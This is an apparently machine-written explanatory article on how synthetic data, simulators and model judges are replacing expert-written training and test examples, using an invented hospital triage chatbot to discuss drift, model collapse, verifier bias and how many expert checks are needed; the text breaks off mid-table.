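# Keeping human experts in the loop when synthetic data or simulators replace expert-written examples

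## Expert-written examples and what is replacing them

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent and gives it a good deal of knowledge, but it does not yet reliably answer questions well. To improve its answers, developers train it further on examples of good work and test it on problems with known answers. In medicine, law, programming and other skilled fields, they have long paid specialists to supply these examples and problems. An *expert-written example* is a task, answer, label or grading rule that a qualified specialist has written to train or test a model.

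Models now do much of this work. *Synthetic data* means examples, labels or scores that come from a model or program rather than a person, and the model that produces them is the *generator*. Generated material is cheap and plentiful, but it may not reflect what a competent doctor or lawyer would say. The usual proposed safeguard is *expert review*, in which a specialist checks, edits or rejects the material without having to write it.

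### Four routes into a model

In an invented case, a hospital wants a chatbot that reads patients' messages to their doctors and sorts them by urgency. It adopts the six-level scale that Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, developed with clinicians at an American medical centre. The scale runs from Level 1, emergency care, and Level 2, same-day care, down to Level 6, no medical attention needed. A 58-year-old woman writes that her jaw has ached since breakfast and she feels clammy. She thinks a new pillow is the cause. A triage nurse sees a possible heart attack and puts the message at Level 1.

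The most direct way for the nurse to pass on that judgement is to demonstrate it. She writes the answer she would give, including the advice to call an ambulance, and the developer trains the chatbot to imitate it. Training adjusts the model's weights to make her answer a more probable response to that message. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step when it built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

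Choosing between answers is quicker than writing them. For a preference label, the chatbot produces two replies and the nurse marks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict her choices. It gives each reply a score, and in the standard formulation the probability that she prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a 2-point lead gives about 88%. The chatbot then answers new messages, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on 33,000 prompts, then ran this last stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Even in the classic human-feedback method, a model's scores replace the expert's judgement for much of the training.

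A *rubric* is a list of criteria, usually with points, for grading an answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a training signal. In their simplest version the reward is the total weight of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. For the jaw-pain message the nurse might list five, here with the weights that the researchers used:

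- the reply assigns Level 1 (essential, 1.0)
- it tells the patient to call an ambulance now (essential, 1.0)
- it explains why jaw pain can matter (important, 0.7)
- it uses plain words (optional, 0.3)
- it avoids suggesting a home remedy (pitfall, 0.9)

The weights add up to 3.9. A reply that does everything except mention the ambulance scores 2.9/3.9, or 0.74, even though following it could kill her. The researchers sampled sixteen answers to each prompt and shifted their model towards the better-scoring ones, so training would reinforce this reply whenever the other fifteen scored lower. Setting the weights is therefore a clinical decision. In the version that performed best, a judging model used the whole rubric to give a single mark, which left the weighting to that model.

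The nurse's decision can also serve as a test item. The developer holds some messages back, records her level for each as the *reference label*, the answer the dataset treats as correct, and counts how often the chatbot matches it. Test items do not change the model's weights, but they influence which version of the chatbot reaches patients. A reference label does not always come directly from an expert. Gatto and colleagues had a language model read clinicians' real replies and infer the level from them, so that "go to the emergency department" became Level 1. They then kept a pair of messages for testing only if two further model checks, with different prompts, agreed on which message was more urgent.

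### What models take over, and why developers let them

A generator can write the patients' messages, the nurse's answers and the rubric. A *simulator* is a model or program that plays a user, patient or working environment. It can answer for the woman when the chatbot asks whether the pain spreads to her arm, so the hospital can run thousands of such exchanges without involving a patient. A *model judge*, often called LLM-as-a-judge, is a language model that scores another model's output. It can choose the better of two replies or check a reply against the rubric. A *verifier* is any person or program that accepts or rejects generated examples before they are used. A program can test code by running it, but there is no comparable test for how urgent a patient's message is.

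These parts can be combined into a process that involves no people. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a recipe for training models that use software tools. One model invents a user's request, a second carries it out in a simulated environment, and a checker keeps only the coherent runs. Developers can overlook how far this substitution has gone. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 practitioners in 2024, and several who used models to score outputs did not at first think of the scores as data.

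Cost is the most obvious reason for the switch. In another textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a model's label at less than a cent. The gap is wider when the labels come from specialists. An inbox of only 30 messages contains 435 pairs to compare, and Gatto and colleagues paid nurses and physicians $50 an hour, so they could not afford a second opinion on every pair. By contrast, *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run in which a model judge applied expert-curated criteria, about seven per prompt, for roughly $12 in total.

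Speed matters as well. One practitioner whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed worked at an organisation where dozens of teams tested models every week, and human graders could not keep up. Generators can also cover rare cases. Few women write to their doctor about a pillow and a heart attack, but a generator can produce five hundred such messages in an afternoon. This benefit is less reliable than it looks, because many of the practitioners they interviewed found that generated data depicted small groups inaccurately.

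The remaining reason is that models may write as well as the specialists. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model using rubrics from different sources and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written grading criteria. The model scored 34.8% with human-written rubrics, 35.9% with rubrics that another model wrote from reference answers, and 32.0% with rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers. The one-point lead is too small to show that models write better rubrics, but the four-point drop without reference answers suggests that the guidance in those answers mattered more than who drafted the rubrics.

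### From human demonstrations to present practice

Simulated data goes back at least to the 1970s, but it took over language-model training in only about four years. In March 2022 the InstructGPT team still relied on 40 contractors, picked with a screening test, to write demonstrations and rank outputs. In December 2022 *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started from 175 hand-written tasks and used OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce more. Each prompt showed the model eight sample tasks, six written by humans and two by the model, and a filter discarded new tasks that too closely resembled old ones, leaving 52,445 instructions. The same month *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels of harmful output with about ten written principles. The model criticised and revised its own answers using a principle, and a model then chose the less harmful of two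 answers on the same basis, while the labels for helpfulness still came from humans. Larger generated datasets followed in 2023, once GPT-4-class models could both write and grade reliably, and by 2025 public collections held more than a million examples. The use of rubrics as rewards also spread that year. According to Lambert, generated answers have now largely displaced human demonstrations, but leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people still have to establish the correct answers for tests.

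### Three forms of drift

*Drift from expert judgement* is a growing gap between what the data or the grader rewards and what current experts would endorse. It can happen because the generated data changes, because the grader changes, or because experts change their views while the data stays the same. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to know which one is responsible.

Suppose the hospital's generator writes new messages every month, using last month's as its samples. Over time, the patients in them all come to name their symptom, say how long it has lasted and ask a clear question. Messages like the one from the woman with the pillow disappear, and a chatbot that scores well on the generated messages misses her when she really writes in. The story is hypothetical, but it starts from a real problem. Gatto and colleagues found that generated messages did not match patients'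 tone and style well, and their team wrote 60 by hand instead. (They named the set PMR-Synth, although it is expert-written by the definition above.) The narrowing can also continue through training, because each newly trained model may become the next generator. Its extreme form is model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on model output.

Scores can also change when the messages stay the same but the company behind the judge releases a new version. If a vague reply to the jaw-pain message used to earn 5 out of 10 and now earns 8, the chatbot learns to give vague replies. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 judge models on 2,377 student essays and found that all five version changes shifted the scores, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) held the prompts and a pool of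 research proposals fixed while upgrading the judge. One upgrade mainly made the marks more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation, which a developer can correct by recalibrating. Another, from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, left the judge giving the same mark to 93% of the proposals and changed 59% of the top-ranked selection. Recalibrating can't fix that, because the marks mostly no longer separate good proposals from bad ones. The same upgrade caused no such collapse when the judge reviewed code. Essays and research proposals are very different from patient messages, so the sizes of these shifts will not carry over to the hospital, but an upgrade still needs to be checked on the hospital's own material.

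*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a check that takes fairly little effort. The current judge periodically re-scores a fixed set of items with human labels. Because the items and labels never change, any change in the scores must come from the judge. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts.

Fixed labels don't help, however, with the remaining form of drift, in which the labels themselves go out of date. If the hospital's cardiologists decide to see a certain kind of palpitation the same day instead of within three days, thousands of stored messages will still carry the old level, and a chatbot that follows the new rule will lose marks. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in a benchmark (a standard test set) whose questions rest on cancer treatment guidelines. The guidelines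 for the most common type of lung cancer go through four to six versions a year, and only 43.8% of the lung-cancer questions still agreed with current guidance. The liver-cancer questions from the same period had hardly gone out of date. On the outdated lung-cancer questions, every model that the researchers had updated scored worse than the model they started from, because the test penalised correct answers.

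Generating new data may not help if the generator's knowledge is also out of date. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tests for this by showing a model an earlier recommendation with its year and asking for the current one.

### How much the expert decides

*Expert influence* is the degree to which an expert's decision changes what a model is trained on or how it is scored. The phrase "a nurse was involved" can describe very different amounts of influence. The table is ordered from most to least influence.

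| The nurse's role | What she settles | What she leaves to models |
|---|---|---|
| Writes examples | The case, the level and the wording | Nothing within the example |
| Writes principles or a rubric | What counts as good, and how much each point counts | The cases, the answers, and how a criterion applies to each |
| Edits drafts | The final form of each draft | Which cases arise, and the first answer |
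| Accepts or rejects | Which finished examples stay | Everything inside them |
| Checks a sample | Whether a batch looks acceptable | All the examples that nobody opens |

Second place is debatable. A rubric affects every answer that the judge grades, so a nurse who writes one may shape the chatbot more than a colleague who writes fifty demonstrations. But the judge applies her words to cases she never sees. Editing may be weaker than it looks because of anchoring, the pull of a suggested answer on the reviewer's judgement. Accepting or rejecting is more limited, because the nurse can reject a bad message but cannot add the woman with the pillow if the generator never wrote her. These roles can also be combined. For WANLI, a dataset cited by van Duijn and colleagues, a model proposed difficult examples and human annotators filtered and relabelled them.

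At the bottom of the table, experts can have no influence on the data. For *Self-Instruct*, one of the researchers reviewed 200 of the 82,439 generated task instances, about one in 400. The answer was correct in 58% of them, and only 54% were valid in every respect. The review measured the data's quality but did not change the data. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on it anyway, and the model became far better at following instructions. That was a reasonable choice for a general-purpose model in 2022, but a hospital could hardly accept so many errors in its urgency labels. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) recommends human audits at every stage, from generation through curation to evaluation. A developer could follow that advice by spot-checking each stage and still leave the nurse with almost nothing to decide.

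### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Before a hospital lets a model judge stand in for the nurse, it will want to know how often the two agree. *Raw agreement* is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to grasp and easy to inflate, because two raters who both say "not urgent" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time, whatever they make of the difficult messages. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It takes the raw agreement, subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance, and divides the result by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

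kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three invented comparisons below each use 100 messages, with the six levels reduced to "urgent" and "not urgent".

| | Half the messages urgent | Few messages urgent | Few urgent, and the judge never says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say urgent | 45 | 2 | 0 |
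| Only the nurse says urgent | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Only the judge says urgent | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Both say not urgent | 45 | 88 | 93 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 87% | 93% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0 |

In the middle column, the nurse and the judge each call 7 messages in 100 urgent. If they did so independently, both would say "urgent" for 0.07 × 0.07 of the messages and "not urgent" for 0.93 × 0.93, so they would agree on about 87%. The observed 90% is barely better, and kappa is 0.23. The judge missed five of the seven messages the nurse called urgent. The right-hand column is worse still, because the judge never calls a message urgent yet has the highest raw agreement of the three.

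Kappa treats a false alarm and a missed heart attack as equal errors, and it depends heavily on how common urgent messages are, so values from two different inboxes are hard to compare. It also doesn't show which rater is right, and experts disagree among themselves. Gatto and colleagues had two experts judge the same 20 pairs of messages. The experts agreed on 17 (85%), and Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement, was 0.63. With so few pairs, one more disagreement would have lowered the raw figure by five percentage points. Still, the result gives a rough upper limit for a model judge, since one that matched either expert 85% of the time would be doing about as well as the other expert.

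Many studies of model judges report a correlation instead, which measures whether two raters rank items in a similar order. It doesn't show whether a rater is uniformly harsh or generous. Sunkavalli's 12 judges all had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human essay scores, but the harshest and most lenient were 219 points apart on the 1,000-point scale.

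## Mathematical models of repeated training on generated data

A language model has far too many weights for anyone to calculate what fifty rounds of retraining, each on the previous month's generated messages, would do to the hospital's chatbot. Researchers therefore study the same loop in models simple enough to solve, such as a bell curve, a table of counts or a straight-line fit. They can use these models to explain why generated data become less varied and what a reviewer can do about it. It is less clear how well the results carry over to language models.

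### How a bell curve collapses

Suppose the generator models only the length of a message, and that lengths follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ². It takes n real messages, estimates the mean and variance of their lengths, and draws n new lengths from a normal distribution with those values. Then it discards the old lengths, fits the new ones, and repeats.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. On average it comes out slightly too small, because a sample's own mean lies closer to its members than the true mean does. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n)σ². Every round applies the same factor again, so after k rounds

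expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^k × σ²

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds, and in the long run none is.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the variance estimate and keeps the expected variance constant across rounds. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that even with this correction the variance goes to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and repeated multiplication by such factors shrinks the variance over time. For example, 1.5 and 0.5 average 1, but multiplying by both gives 0.75. The expected variance stays constant because a few runs have enormous variance while the variance shrinks in nearly all the others.

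The mean also drifts, because each fit carries over the sampling error of the previous one. Under maximum likelihood, these errors add up to an expected squared distance of σ² from the true mean. The final generator produces messages that are all the same length, typically about one original standard deviation from the true average.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the number of rounds to collapse grows roughly in proportion to n. By the formula above, the expected variance halves about every 0.69n rounds. If a hospital retrained monthly on 100,000 messages, the expected variance would take more than five thousand years to halve. Sampling error alone is therefore hardly a threat for ordinary messages.

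### Why rare cases go first

The data can also be modeled as a list of message types with a count for each, instead of a bell curve. If messages like the one from the woman who blames her pillow for a heart attack appear λ times in the original data, the chance that the next batch contains none is about e^−λ. Once the count is zero, the generator gives that type a probability of zero, and it never reappears. Suresh and colleagues' formula gives the following chances for a type that makes up a small part of a large dataset.

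| Times the case occurs in the original data | Chance it is gone after 1 round | Chance it is gone after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 42% |
| 50 | practically zero | 0.02% |

The size of the dataset hardly matters here. One such woman among 100,000 messages is as vulnerable as one among 1,000.

Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of unusual cases *early* model collapse. They call it *late* collapse when the output bears little resemblance to the original. Early collapse should worry a hospital more, because it would barely change a score averaged over all messages.

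A table of counts exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it can't produce a type that isn't in its data, whereas a language model can produce a new combination, such as a pillow with a heart attack. But language models have other sources of error, since their form and training procedure are imperfect. Shumailov and colleagues tested a small one, OPT-125m, by repeatedly fine-tuning it on the previous model's version of a set of Wikipedia articles. Without any original data, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. Keeping a random 10% of the original data made the deterioration minor. The generated text became less varied, concentrating on what the first model had found most probable, but it also acquired errors in the form of a tail of sequences that the first model would never have written.

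### Keeping the real data

The proofs of collapse assume that each generation trains only on the output of the one before. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that developers seldom throw data away. Meta's training data grew from 1.4 trillion tokens (word fragments) for the first Llama model to 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. The researchers therefore kept the original data and added each generation's output to it.

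They solved this case for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d features. Each round adds T data points, whose labels carry random noise with variance σ². The first model, fitted to real data alone, has an expected error of E = σ²d/(T − d − 1). After n generations the error is

- E × n, if new data replace the old
- E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), if data accumulate

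The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Under replacement, every round's noise enters the model in full. Under accumulation, round i supplies only 1/i of the data, so its noise moves the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100 times the original under replacement and 1.63 times the original under accumulation.

Accumulation also makes the dataset larger, which might explain the benefit by itself. To check, the researchers considered a developer who discards the old data but generates i times as much in round i. The error then grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, reaching about 5 times the original after 100. The larger dataset helps, but at that rate of growth it doesn't make up for the loss of the real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) showed that faster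 growth can keep the error from growing without limit, though it also requires more computing.

In experiments with small language models trained on children's stories, replacing the original data with generated data raised the test error every time, while adding generated data to the original kept the error level or lowered it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment supports keeping the starting data, whoever wrote them, but provides little evidence about human writing in particular. Accumulating data worked less well with images of faces. The error still rose slowly, and accumulation slowed the loss of minor details but did not stop it, so the generated faces still differed in major respects such as gender but lost their glasses and accessories.

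*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier result that, for the bell curve, accumulating data with n = 100 preserves about 98% of the expected variance indefinitely. Accumulation bounds the error, but the final model still does worse than one trained only on the real data, as *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes. Accumulation also retains any labels that have gone out of date.

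### Adding a reviewer

Storing data differently doesn't give a model any new knowledge of its task. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, make this precise with the data processing inequality, a theorem by which no computation on data can create information about where the data came from. If X is the task, Z_t the model after round t, and S a signal from outside, such as a nurse's decisions, then

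I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t)

where I stands for the information that one thing carries about another. The last term is what the nurse knows that the model doesn't. Without her it vanishes, and the model's information about the task can only stay the same or fall. Li and colleagues saw something like this in a model judge that they retrained on its own verdicts. The answers it graded never changed, but it became stricter each time and ended up rejecting nearly everything.

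Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what happens when a verifier accepts or rejects each generated example. Their model is again a linear regression:

1. The correct answer to a case x is y = x·θ* plus noise, where θ* is the list of true weights. For the hospital, x might record the patient's age and symptoms, and y the urgency.
2. The first model estimates these weights from n₀ real examples by least squares.
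3. The verifier has its own weights, θc, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". The distance between θc and θ* is its bias. It accepts an example if |y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc, which means that the answer lies close enough to the one the verifier would expect. The radius r sets how strict it is, and σc allows for ordinary noise.
4. The model generates answers, the verifier filters them, and a new model fits only the accepted ones. Then the cycle repeats.

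The verifier never reveals θc, so the role suits a nurse, who can tell that a rating is wrong but couldn't write down the weights behind her judgement.

A model fitted to few real examples is off by a random amount. Filtering lowers the variance by removing many of the answers that stray furthest because of this error, but the accepted answers cluster around θc, so they carry the verifier's bias.

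The simplest version, in which the model estimates a single average, shows how the two compare. Measure errors in units of the noise variance, and let the verifier accept answers within one standard deviation of its centre. The original error is 1/n₀. For a small bias b, their formula for the error after one round comes to about

0.085/n₀ + 0.29/n₁ + 0.5b²

where n₁ is the number of accepted examples. With 100 real and 10,000 accepted examples, an unbiased verifier cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0009, a large improvement for a series of yes-or-no answers. If the verifier is off by more than about 0.13 standard deviations, however, the round makes the model worse. With 10,000 real examples and an ample supply of generated ones, the break-even point falls to about 0.013. The better the model already is, the more accurate its reviewer has to be.

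Over many rounds, the verifier's bias determines where the model ends up. Yi and colleagues proved that if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model converges to θc. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to θc by a factor below 1, apart from sampling noise, which larger batches remove. The model converges to the true weights only if the verifier happens to share them. A stricter verifier makes the model converge to θc faster.

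The proof requires a verifier that rejects errors in both directions. Suppose the nurse removes messages whose urgency is rated too high but never notices those rated too low. Yi and colleagues showed that with such a one-sided filter, the estimate drifts without limit, in this example towards ever lower urgency.

### A toy reviewer who is slightly wrong

In a toy example without the noise, the true value is 10, the reviewer's centre is 9, and each round halves the gap between the model and the reviewer.

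| Model starts at | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 | 8.25 | 8.63 | 9 |
| 9.8 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 9 |
| 12 | 10.5 | 9.75 | 9.38 | 9 |

The model that starts at 6 improves every round and stops one unit short of the truth. The model that starts at 9.8 is closer to the truth than its reviewer, and it gets worse from the first round. For the model that starts at 12, the error falls from 2 to 0.25 in the first two rounds and then rises to 1, so a developer who judged the method by those two rounds would continue training.

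Suppose medical knowledge changes, so that the true value rises to 12, and the reviewer, who keeps up with her field, moves from 9 to 11. If she reviews new examples, a model centred at 9 moves to 10, then 10.5, then 10.75, and approaches 11, one unit from the truth as before. If the developer reuses her stored approvals, the model stays at 9 and the error is 3, even though every approval was sound by her standards when she gave it. Collecting more of these old approvals would only hold the model more firmly at 9.

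If her centre instead rises by half a unit every round, a model trained on fresh reviews settles half a unit behind it, while a model trained on the old approvals falls another half unit behind each round.

### Tests on digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues also tried the loop on real generative models. They trained a small image generator on only 500 handwritten digits and used a second network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, as the verifier. Each round they kept the 10% of images of each digit that the verifier rated most real. They selected within each digit because the easy ones would otherwise have crowded out the rest.

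After 40 rounds, the best model reached a Fréchet Inception Distance of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. This metric measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Without a verifier, quality deteriorated severely. The generator started from 500 real images, but the strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000, so much of the generator's improvement came indirectly from real data. With weaker verifiers, quality plateaued early or declined. When the generator started from all 60,000 images, filtering still prevented collapse but no longer improved the generator.

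The negative evidence lower bound, a different measure, shows how well the model accounts for real digits it hasn't seen. In runs of 50 rounds, it improved for roughly the first 10 to 15 and then worsened, ending near 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. The images kept getting sharper during this decline. A developer who tracked only how realistic the images looked, which is what the verifier had rewarded, would have missed it.

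For news summaries, the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, on an eighth of a dataset of articles with human-written summaries. The model then summarised the training articles, and the developers' filter kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Over 15 rounds, the scores rose and then levelled off. Without filtering, they fluctuated around the starting value but did not collapse. The filter compared each summary with a correct answer, which a nurse reviewing new messages would not have. Neither experiment used human reviewers.

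### Strict reviewers and discarded cases

A stricter review would be a natural response to a biased or careless one. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) studied strictness alone by giving the verifier perfect knowledge of the truth. The verifier accepts any answer within a threshold δ of the correct one. Sheen and Zhou drew the inputs at random, whereas Yi and colleagues fixed the inputs' directions to keep the mathematics tractable.

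Even this ideal verifier can be too strict. Once δ is small, halving it roughly halves the number of accepted examples. When developers update only some of the model's weights, a common way to reduce computation, shrinking δ first lowers the error and then raises it.

The generator also needs some randomness. If its answers hardly vary, the verifier mostly accepts cases that the model already gets right, and training on those improves it little. When all the weights change and the answers vary enough, halving δ cuts the error inherited from the first model to roughly a sixteenth, as long as enough examples survive and still represent the cases the model will be used on. Under these conditions, repeated rounds shrink that error geometrically.

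Accepting or rejecting whole examples can therefore remove useful hard cases. Suppose the generator writes about the woman with the pillow but wrongly labels her message Level 5. If the nurse rejects the example, she discards the message along with the label. If she could correct the label instead, the hospital would keep a case its chatbot needs.

### How selection narrows variety

Many developers ask people which of several answers they like best, and train the next model on the winners. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed this loop for users whose tastes don't change. If r(x) is the reward users get from answer x, and they choose from a very large batch, the next model produces x with probability

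p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × e^{r(x)} / (average of e^{r} over the current model's answers)

Each round multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e to the power of their difference in reward. If two styles of reply start out equally common and users prefer one, giving it a reward 0.1 higher, that style makes up 73% of the two after 10 rounds and over 99% after 50. Average reward rises throughout, while variety falls until only the highest-scoring answers remain.

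Whether this does harm depends on what people select. If the nurse chooses urgency levels for one particular message, the developer wants the model to settle on her choice. But if she chooses realistic patient messages, the same process removes messages from patients who write oddly. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, saw this narrowing in an image generator, which produced more and more aeroplanes because they were the preferred class. When some of the curation was malicious, a limited amount of real data did not undo the damage.

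Selection can reduce diversity even when all earlier data is kept. Qiao and colleagues imagine hospitals that cannot share records, so each checks generated data against its own patients. Every round, a hospital keeps the examples closest to its local ideal and adds them to everything it already has, including the original data. They proved that the variance of the whole collection still goes to zero, following a power law in the number of rounds.

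A rough calculation from their update rule shows how fast variance can shrink. It assumes a bell curve already centered on the local ideal, ignores sampling noise, and has the verifier discard the half of each batch farthest from that ideal. About 14% of the variance is left after 10 rounds and 2% after 100, compared with the 98% that plain accumulation preserves.

Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss by building a shared reference from several institutions without exchanging raw records. A hospital might also change the question its nurses ask when they check messages. Qiao and colleagues' proof is about a verifier that prefers whatever lies near its ideal, much like a nurse who asks "Does this look like our patients?" If she asks "Is this urgency level right?" instead, she can accept a very strange message, so the theorem doesn't apply to her in the same way.

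### How far the assumptions hold

Real reviewers' preferences change over time, partly because of the model itself. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) represents this by shifting users' preferences slightly towards the model's output after every round. With generated data alone, almost any answer that starts with a large enough advantage can become the only one the model produces, a result the paper calls "winner lock-in". Mixing in enough reference data each round makes the system reach the same outcome from every starting point.

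The toy reviewer can move in the same way. If the model starts at 6 and the reviewer at 9, and she drifts a tenth of the remaining gap towards the model after each round, they meet at about 8.7. She is then further from the truth than when she began, but a hospital that tracked only their agreement would see steady improvement.

Li and colleagues conclude that the outside signal must stay stable, and they cite an Anthropic system that uses a fixed evaluator for this reason. A fixed evaluator does keep the model from influencing the signal, but it also preserves what its makers believed when they froze it. The hospital needs a standard that changes with its cardiologists' judgment but is not influenced by its chatbot. That probably means asking the cardiologists again, preferably before they see the chatbot's answer. The number of cases they would need to judge is a statistical question.

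The simplicity of the models is a more serious limitation. A regression has one correct set of weights, but Yi and colleagues concede that a single "true model" may not exist for natural language. Clinicians disagree about urgency, so a team of nurses has several centres, and the theorem doesn't determine which one a chatbot would approach. The equations also can't predict how quickly it would do so, because the factor by which each round closes the gap depends on the model, the filter and the task. The predicted direction of the pull is more credible, because the digit experiments showed both the early gains and the later reversal.

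A completely closed loop is also rare. Developers buy new human data, switch generators and learn from real users, and each of these can bring in information that the equations leave out. Even a model that checks its own work can improve. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model trained on its own unfiltered code got worse on two versions of a programming benchmark, while training on code that had passed its own checks made it better. The data processing inequality allows this because it limits how much a model knows about a task, not how well it uses that knowledge. A model may recognise a faulty program more reliably than it can write a sound one. But a model that has never learned that jaw pain can signal a heart attack won't learn it by checking its own answers.

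## Statistical theory of how much expert checking is needed

How many items the nurse has to check depends on what the hospital wants to know. A few hundred checks can show that most of a batch is sound, but the hospital would learn little from them about a rare kind of message. A model judge can also replace fewer of the nurse's checks than one would expect from its agreement with the nurse.

### What a clean sample proves

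Suppose the nurse takes 300 generated messages at random from a large batch, checks the urgency level on each and finds no faults. If the true fault rate were p, the probability of finding none would be (1 − p)^300. At p = 1% this is 4.9%, so she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, when n items are checked and all are clean, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 3/n. This bound is almost the same whether the batch holds 10,000 messages or a million. A single fault among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

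This bound applies to the batch as a whole. If messages like the one from the woman with the pillow make up 1% of the batch, the sample will contain about three of them. Three correct labels rule out only fault rates above 63% for that kind of message, because a generator that mislabels 63% of them still has a 5% chance of getting three in a row right. If the generator mislabels half of these messages and nothing else, the overall fault rate is 0.5%, and the nurse has a 22% chance of finding no faults.

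To get the same 1% bound for these messages alone, she needs 300 of them, and a plain random sample would need about 30,000 messages to include that many. *Stratified sampling* requires far fewer checks. The hospital sorts the batch into groups, or strata, and the nurse checks a random sample from each. A program could do the sorting by picking out any mention of jaw, chest or arm pain. To get the overall fault rate, she weights each group's rate by its share of the batch. If she finds 20 faults in 100 messages from the group that makes up 1% of the batch, and 4 in 200 from the rest, the overall rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.2%. Pooling the two samples without weights would give 8%.

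Checking a larger share of cases from small groups makes the overall estimate less precise. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, measured this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, revealed 200 of the correct answers, estimated the model's accuracy, and repeated this 5,000 times. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when they sampled equal numbers from each group. It was 2.46 when they sampled in proportion to group size, slightly better than the roughly 2.8 expected from a simple random sample. A hospital would therefore do well to set a minimum number of reviews for each dangerous group and spread the rest in proportion to group size. However, it can only set minimums for groups it has thought of, and it is unlikely to think of one for heart attacks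 blamed on pillows before seeing such a case.

### Correcting a model judge with a small expert sample

Now suppose the hospital wants to know what share of its chatbot's answers the nurse would accept. A model judge can mark all of them, but its marks may be biased. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues set out a way to use such marks without trusting them. It adapts an older technique from survey sampling:

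1. The judge marks a large number of answers, and the hospital takes the average.
2. The nurse and the judge both mark a small random sample from the same source.
3. The hospital adds the average gap between them, expert minus judge, to the judge's overall average.

In an invented example, the judge passes 92% of 10,000 answers. The nurse then marks another 200.

| | Nurse passes | Nurse fails | Total |
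|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 156 | 26 | 182 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

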